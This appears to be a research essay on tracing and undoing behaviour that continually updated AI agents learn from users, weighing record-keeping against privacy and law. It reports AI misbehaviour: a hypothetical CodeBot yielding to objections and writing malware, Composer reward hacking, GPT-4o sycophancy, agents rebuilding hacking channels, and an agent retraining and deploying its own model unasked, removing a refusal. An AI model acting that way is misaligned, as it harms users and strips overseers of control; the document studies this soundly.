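If v is an example of CodeBot writing malware after an objection, a positive score means that event z made this response more likely.

Once the event is gone, its score is useful only if the operator has labelled it with information such as the date and user group. Daily totals for 100 test cases and 50 groups would take about 7 megabytes a year. They could show that most of the push towards malware came from one group in March, but not what those users had written.

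The main limitation, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), is that the test cases must exist before training starts. CodeBot's operator could use the launch tests for refusals but would have no scores for an unforeseen harm. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method was designed for plain gradient steps and doesn't carry over directly to optimisers such as Adam.

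Adding up immediate effects can also exaggerate an event's lasting influence, because later updates may shrink it, as they do in the one-weight agent.

To prepare for unforeseen harms, the operator could save a compressed gradient for each session and later compare these with the gradient of a newly discovered behaviour. At 4,096 numbers per session, the size used in SELECT, a million sessions would take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The comparison would be approximate unless checkpoints from the same period survived, and the saved gradients might reveal something about users' messages.

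Full gradients could also help reverse changes. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* mentions a method by Graves and colleagues that stores the gradients from training and uses them to move the model back toward an earlier state. But even one running total per user group would be as large as the model, and subtracting it would have the same flaw as dropping an early adapter.

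The designs differ most in whether they help find the cause of a change. Certified regions don't help with this, while scores identify likely causes without undoing anything.

| Design | What it helps diagnose | What it can undo | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters or shards | Which period, group or shard carries the behaviour | Everything learned in one part, exactly only if the parts learned independently | Slower learning or interference between adapters; for SISA, many times the computing per answer |
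| Gradient routing | Whether a behaviour depends on the reserved weights | Kinds of learning chosen in advance, with some leakage | Labels at the time of each update; about 5% to 6% slower learning in Shilov and colleagues' test |
| Certified region | Nothing about causes | Nothing, but it blocks updates that could break the certified property | Much less room to learn, especially in deep networks |
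| Scores or compressed gradients | Which periods or groups pushed towards a behaviour | Nothing directly | Little computing or storage for scores; test cases chosen in advance, or gigabytes of gradients |

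## What operators of continually updated systems have seen and done

Jackson and colleagues adjust all the weights of their coding assistant, Composer, at every update, so they can't undo something it learned by removing one part of the network. Their company, Cursor, has still found and corrected bad habits that Composer learned from its users. OpenAI has done the same with models in ChatGPT, which it updates less often. Both companies had resources that CodeBot's operator lacks, such as earlier versions, running measurements or stored training outputs. Nobody seems to have published a case in which the operator had kept no records at all. Because companies can report only the faults they noticed, their accounts show how quickly a change can appear and what revealed it, but not how much drift goes unnoticed or how often an investigation succeeds.

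### How much learning reaches the weights

Self-improving agents are moving from prototypes into deployed systems, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These agents can also improve through their prompts, memory or tools, without changing their weights.

Labs less often update a model's weights with lessons from use. The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the leading labs waste most of what their models encounter in use. He estimates that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its computing to run models for users, and says that almost none of this improves the models. In his view, lessons from long experience have to go into the weights, because a store of past conversations would keep growing. The opposing view is that a model that could fit six months of work in its input wouldn't need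 to change its weights at all. Labs do train on some user feedback, but they usually collect it first and then release a new version.

Cursor replaces Tab, its autocomplete model, several times a day, an approach it describes as unusual. Most providers release a new model every few months. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* gives the turnaround as 1.5 to 2 hours.

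The aim was for Tab to show a suggestion only when the user was likely enough to accept it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a points, a rejected one costs b points, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion pays on average only when

pa − (1 − p)b > 0, or p > b/(a + b)

With a = 3 and b = 1, Tab should show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. ZenML reports that the trained model showed 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a larger share of them.

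### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer carries out whole tasks, and its cycle is longer, at about five hours. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The team then calculates new weights and runs the updated model through tests, including CursorBench. If nothing important has got worse, users receive the new version.

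The team works this fast so that Composer learns from replies that the current version wrote. Training on an older version's replies would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Large batches make auditing harder, because the methods for recovering exact text from a weight change need far smaller ones.

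Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. These showed the modest gains mentioned earlier, with more edits kept in the code, fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and shorter delays. None of these measures would reveal that an assistant had become more willing to write malware, because someone who wanted malware would keep the code and not complain.

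Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These would have the same advantages and drawbacks as separate adapters for user groups, and Cursor would have to test many more models.

### Explaining a fault from the reward rule

Composer's two published faults, the broken commands and needless questions described earlier, both came from gaps in the reward rule.

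Discarding the examples with broken commands kept those commands from being penalized and also made them more likely. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a real attempt 90% of the time and issues a broken command 10% of the time. Most real attempts fail, and each penalty makes another attempt less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken commands become more likely even though no update rewarded one. A log of the examples used in training would not have helped anyone spot this, because it would contain no broken commands. The log would also have to include the discarded examples.

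Composer's needless questions resemble Tab's missing suggestions. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, but it wanted Composer to keep editing, and Composer's reward did not discourage it from avoiding edits. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem through monitoring, and say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the rule alone.

They explain both faults through the reward rule and don't mention inspecting the weights. An operator without an event log can still work out from the reward rule what score a refusal, a question, an apology or a failed command would get. If CodeBot's operator had done this at launch, they could have predicted that giving in to an objection would usually score better than refusing again.

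Monitoring worked for Composer because it edits code constantly, so a fall in editing shows up in the totals. CodeBot's problem is much rarer. If users object to CodeBot's refusal to write malware in one session out of 10,000, a change from never giving in to always giving in would raise the share of all sessions in which it wrote malware by only 0.01 percentage points. To detect that change, the operator would need to count separately how often CodeBot gives in after an objection.

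When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it warned of more reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways, and blamed training on synthetic tasks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it found and diagnosed the problems with "agentic monitoring tools". Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, so Cursor could compare the two models even if it had deleted every earlier version of Composer. But the comparison would also show the effects of all of Cursor's deliberate training. That training took about three-quarters of the computing for Composer 2, which also started from Kimi K2.5.

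Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done penalize faults that a benchmark would not. This is plausible for needless questions, which annoy users waiting for an edit, but much less so for habits that users enjoy.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

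| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolled out the update. |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday the 27th, they could see that something was wrong. |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |

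OpenAI reversed the change before it fully understood the cause. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Stored memories of users also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

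Changes that each pass their own tests can still cause a fault when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.6 higher. The honest reply still leads by 0.4 if only one signal is added, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 if both are. Removing either signal would fix the problem, so neither is the sole cause. OpenAI knew which changes it had combined and could in principle train versions that left each one out, but CodeBot's operator has no list of the changes that came from six months of user feedback.

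OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The A/B test was weak because it relied on much the same approval as the new reward. If users prefer flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the change then looks like an improvement in a test based on their ratings. An A/B test of CodeBot would have the same flaw.

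Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

About five days passed between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the end of the rollback. At Composer's fastest pace, Cursor could release 24 updates in that time. GPT-4o had changed in one large step, so the previous version was an obvious one to restore. If an agent drifts over many small updates, its previous version may be only a few hours older and probably has the same problem.

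### Tracing a habit through stored outputs

OpenAI relied much more on records when it traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained words such as "goblin" with outputs that didn't. The comparison showed that the reward was higher for replies that mentioned the creatures than for otherwise similar replies.

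An operator who had deleted those outputs could still do much of this if the reward came from a model. They could write pairs of replies that were identical except that one mentioned a goblin, and see which scored higher. CodeBot's rewards come from people, so its operator would have to recruit users or simulate them.

OpenAI saw fewer mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking after it retired, in mid-March, the Nerdy personality that had encouraged them. Mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, although that model never launched with the personality. OpenAI also filtered out training data containing creature words, which an operator can do only while it still has the data. Trained habits can also survive a clean-up of the agents' surroundings. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that after a clean-up wiped the channels OpenAI agents had used to coordinate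 hacking, the agents rebuilt them because training had reinforced the behaviour.

### When an agent changes the weights itself

In all these cases, people decided when to train the model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from an AI security company, describes experiments where the agent decided. The same model ran both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. At first, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It retrained the model and deployed the new version, which also changed the model behind future copies of the agent.

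Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task suggested it. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Retraining could also have side effects. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that a retrained model could reproduce some of the fake private details that Irregular had planted in the training data, such as an email address. In another test, Irregular had taught the model to refuse questions about certain names, and the agent's retraining removed the refusal.

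Irregular ran these tests in a controlled environment, so they can't show how often agents do this in real companies. But they suggest how an operator could end up without a log even though nobody chose to discard one. The agent picks the training data, and unless a separate system records its files and commands, the operator may have little except the altered weights. If the operator asks the agent what happened, the altered model may be answering. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify its model, and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

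Some models can also change weights without a training run. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

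Every session with the 27-billion-weight model began from the original weights, so its changes did not build up as CodeBot's did. If a deployed agent edited itself this way, its operator would have no training run to replay, and attribution methods would have no training steps to analyse. The most useful records would be the weights from before and after the edit, and a transcript of the session in which the agent worked it out.

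## Keeping records against protecting privacy

Most records that would help in these investigations also contain what people typed. A log of CodeBot's sessions would hold customers' unreleased code, passwords pasted by mistake and descriptions of unfixed security holes. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a similar problem in insurance. A developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance agents, and one insurance agent's use of it gradually makes it discriminate. A court would want to know where the change came from to decide which of the three is liable, and the best evidence would probably be sessions full of clients' private details. Wilf-Townsend expects models that keep learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring, and warns that this could raise real privacy concerns.

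Deleting the log reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because precise copies of the weights from before and after a small update can be enough to recover the text used in that update. Retraining the model without someone's record, at their request, can also expose that record. Gao and colleagues showed that someone with access to both versions of the model can often tell which record was removed, because the new version fits it less well. An archive of checkpoints kept for rollback contains many such pairs, so it needs much the same protection as a log.

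### What differential privacy hides from an auditor

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's records, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

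and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Practical systems usually allow a small extra term, δ, which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that CodeBot learned from a particular customer, which is odds of 1 to 99. However the auditor analyzes the weights, the evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula, and that ratio can't exceed e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

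| ε | Odds rise at most by a factor of | A 1% suspicion rises at most to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2.38 | 10.8 | 9.8% |
| 9.22 | about 10,100 | 99% |

At ε = 9.22, the formula puts almost no limit on how well a membership test could do. Real tests usually do much worse than the formula allows, so such a model may still be fairly private in practice, but the guarantee doesn't establish that.

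For a group of k people, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, a 1% suspicion that a particular group of five all contributed could rise to 60%, and for a group of ten it could rise to 99.6%. An auditor might still fail to detect the group, but the formula no longer rules detection out. An auditor can therefore find a widespread cause without identifying any single contributor. If thousands of impatient developers wore down CodeBot's refusals, differential privacy needn't stop its operator from finding that out.

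The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each session is a record, ε = 1 gives a customer with ten sessions very little protection, just as it does for the group of ten. Counting all of a user's sessions as one record avoids this.

### A limit on influence as well as on tracing

The same inequality applies to what the agent does. Suppose a CodeBot trained without a certain customer would write malware 1% of the time. With that customer and ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7%. An auditor can't trace the change to one person, although the bound also means that no one person can have done much to cause it. Dixit and colleagues' two-valley model could not satisfy a small ε, because the first event alone decides where the weight settles.

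Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, use a standard way of getting such a guarantee. Each person's update is a list of weight changes, and the system shrinks any update longer than a limit C. It then averages the updates from n people and adds random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

σ = zC/n

where z sets the strength of the noise. For a realistic deployment they propose C = 0.1, n = 1,000 and z = 1, which makes σ equal to 0.0001. One person can also move the average by at most 0.0001, so the noise easily covers anyone's contribution.

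If 200 of the 1,000 people push in the same direction as hard as the limit allows, they move the average by 0.02, or 200 times the noise in that direction. An auditor who knows roughly which direction to check, perhaps from a persona vector, could detect this immediately. The push would be harder to detect from the whole weight diff, because in a model with 4 million weights the noise has a total length of about 0.2, ten times that of the push. A steady push becomes easier to detect over many rounds, since it grows in proportion to the number of rounds while the noise grows with the square root of that number. After 100 rounds, both would have a length of about 2.

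Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. For someone who contributed to all 1,752 of CodeBot's updates in a year, the total would be ε = 17.5, even at ε = 0.01 per update. A tighter calculation, advanced composition, gives a total of about 2.4 if the operator accepts a δ of one in a million. An operator who promises privacy therefore needs a privacy budget that covers every update for as long as the agent is in use, including any extra models trained on the same people's data to investigate a fault.

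The main drawback is that the agent learns less. Gao and colleagues note that differential privacy usually makes models considerably less useful when trained on the same amount of data. The limit on each person's influence also applies to good lessons, so one expert who correctly reports a dangerous bug can't teach CodeBot much more than one troll can.

### Training on phones without a central log

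Phone keyboards have used federated learning for years. The operator's server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed and returns only the weight change. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model, discards the individual contributions and starts another round. The typed text never leaves the phone, so the operator has no central event log.

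A single phone's weight change can still reveal text, which is why some systems add secure aggregation. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, and one phone adds it while the other subtracts it:

- A and B share 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 25.
- A sends 3 + 40 + 7 = 50.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10.
- C sends −2 − 7 − 25 = −34.

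The three messages add up to 6, the same total as the real updates, because the secret numbers cancel. Real systems draw the secrets from a range so large that a message on its own reveals nothing. They also let the other phones help cancel the secrets if one phone loses its connection.

The operator still learns the total. Subtracting one total from another can expose the contribution of a phone included in only one of them, just as it can expose a deleted record. Secure aggregation therefore works best with the noise that differential privacy adds.

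It also stops the operator from identifying a phone that sent a strange update, and makes it harder to check that each phone shrank its update to the limit. A phone that has been tampered with could then have far more influence than is assumed in the privacy calculation, unless the system requires a cryptographic proof of each update's size.

### Finding a fault in text that nobody may read

Augenstein and colleagues at Google asked how engineers could debug such a system. In their first experiment, a fault joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so "Good day" in "Good day to you" became a single unknown word. Engineers would notice a rise in unknown words, but that wouldn't identify the fault, and they couldn't look at the text.

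The researchers solved this by training a second model under the same privacy rules and reading what it wrote. They simulated the keyboard's users with 342,477 people who had posted on the programming site Stack Overflow, and trained a small model to spell out words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. Without the fault, its most likely words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the fault, seven of the top ten contained a space, including "i have" and "i am". An engineer could recognise the problem from that list without seeing any user's sentence. But the privacy guarantee was the weak one in the table, with ε = 9.22.

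The other experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, and a software update that swaps black and white on half the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users whose handwriting the app read well, and another on users whose handwriting it read badly. Comparing the two sets of generated images made the swap obvious, even though the characters were crude. The simulation had only 3,400 users and an ε of about 10 million, which provides no privacy protection. They calculated that an app with 2 million users could get the same image quality with ε between 1.48 and 2.38.

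CodeBot's operator could copy the approach by training a small generator on sessions in which a user objects to a refusal. If the sessions it generated were full of users claiming to work in security, that would point to a cause. The operator would have to train the generator before the original sessions were deleted. Augenstein and colleagues recommend training such models continually so that engineers can compare different periods.

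These faults were planted and affected a tenth of the sentences or half the phones. The paper leaves open how to find a fault that affects very little data. Selecting only the sessions with objections would make a rare problem easier to see, but fewer people would contribute to the generator, and each would need more noise for the same protection.

Privacy guarantees have since become routine in at least one product, Google's Gboard keyboard. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported that Google had deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with these guarantees and would require them for all future launches. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation.

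### Keeping part of a record

An operator who can't justify a full log can still keep some records. The options below suit different kinds of fault and can be combined.

| What the operator keeps | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full sessions for a short time | A sudden fault that someone notices quickly, or a steady drift | An early burst of bad lessons is gone |
| Totals only | A widespread cause that fits a category chosen in advance | No answer to a question nobody thought of |
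| Hashes of sessions | A dispute over whether a known session was in the record | The operator can't read or search anything |
| Encrypted sessions | Almost any investigation, once opened | The data still exist, and others may force them open |

Thirty days is a common retention period. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives it as the normal limit for removing chats that users delete. A log kept that long would have covered the whole GPT-4o sycophancy episode, which lasted about five days, but it would hold only the last sixth of the sessions from CodeBot's six-month drift. If the same kinds of users had been rewarding the same behaviour all along, that sixth would be a fair sample and might be all the operator needed.

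Totals can have a formal privacy guarantee. If each person can add at most 1 to a count, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for ε = 1. A count of 400 users who rewarded CodeBot for giving in would barely change, while a count of 1 would be hidden by the noise. Language models can now produce richer summaries than counts. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, groups similar conversations and shows staff a description of each large group instead of the conversations. Clio doesn't have a formal guarantee, but *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system that does.

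If customers keep copies of their sessions, the operator can delete its own copies and store only a hash of each session, as with checkpoints. A customer who later produces a session can prove that it was in the record. The operator can arrange a million hashes in a tree, so that publishing a single hash commits it to all of them and a proof for one session needs only 20 others. Someone could hash likely messages and look for a match, so the operator hashes each session together with a long random number, which the customer keeps and the operator deletes. A matching hash doesn't show that the session changed CodeBot, or even that an update used it.

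The hard part of keeping encrypted logs is deciding who can open them. The operator can split the key so that no single person has it. The holders could be the operator's privacy officer, an outside auditor and a users' representative. Suppose the key is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each holder one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key at x = 0, but lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

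Encrypting each user's sessions with a separate key makes deletion easier, since destroying the key makes those sessions unreadable in every backup. The agent still retains what it has already learned from them. Google encrypts some keyboard data so that only a published program running on protected hardware can decrypt it. Phone owners then depend less on the key holders' judgement, but investigators can run only the analyses that the program allows.

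### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an operator keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. It sets no fixed number of days, so CodeBot's operator would have to explain why tracing possible future faults takes a year of sessions and not a month. People can also demand erasure in certain circumstances, though exceptions include data that the operator must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim.

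Erasing the sessions may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Two precise checkpoints, saved before and after a small update, might well fail that test.

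The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't expressly mention the rewards or examples behind a weight update, so an operator might comply and still be unable to explain a new preference.

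Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other law, particularly data protection law, can override both minimums, but the GDPR makes an exception for legal duties to keep data, so the boundary between the two laws is not entirely clear. If logs were kept for only six months, the earliest sessions in a slow drift like CodeBot's would be due for deletion just as the operator noticed the problem. Providers must keep technical documentation of the system for ten years, but this does not include its conversations.

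For high-risk systems that continue to learn, *Article 15 accuracy robustness and cybersecurity* requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. CodeBot's drift is roughly this kind of feedback loop. The rule calls for prevention, and an operator could follow it without keeping any particular record.

As of December 2026, none of these AI Act duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation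 doesn't settle whether months of learning from users would count as a design change. A general coding assistant like CodeBot is probably not high-risk in any case.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to order operators under its supervision to keep any data the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order can stop future deletion, but it can't recover records of events that an agent has already discarded.

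### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright suit that The New York Times had filed in late 2023, a US court ordered OpenAI to retain its chat logs, including chats that users had deleted (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). The order applied to ChatGPT's consumer versions and to most developers who used OpenAI's models, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy promises.

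OpenAI's general preservation duty ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news publishers had listed.

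OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored conversations, and only to meet legal obligations. Keeping this huge record creates risks for the people in it, but engineers can't use it to trace the source of a model's bad habit.

Outsiders have had more success with a separate sample. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, including those unrelated to the publishers' work. The judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that these were protected enough by the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the use of the material. Even if an operator encrypts a log and sets conditions for opening it, a court may set different conditions.

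In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In August, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order.

The 2025 order didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their conversations. US operators generally have to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit, but this duty doesn't require them to create records. A company worried about litigation therefore has a reason to build an agent that discards its experiences at once, even if it could afford to keep them and its users wouldn't object.
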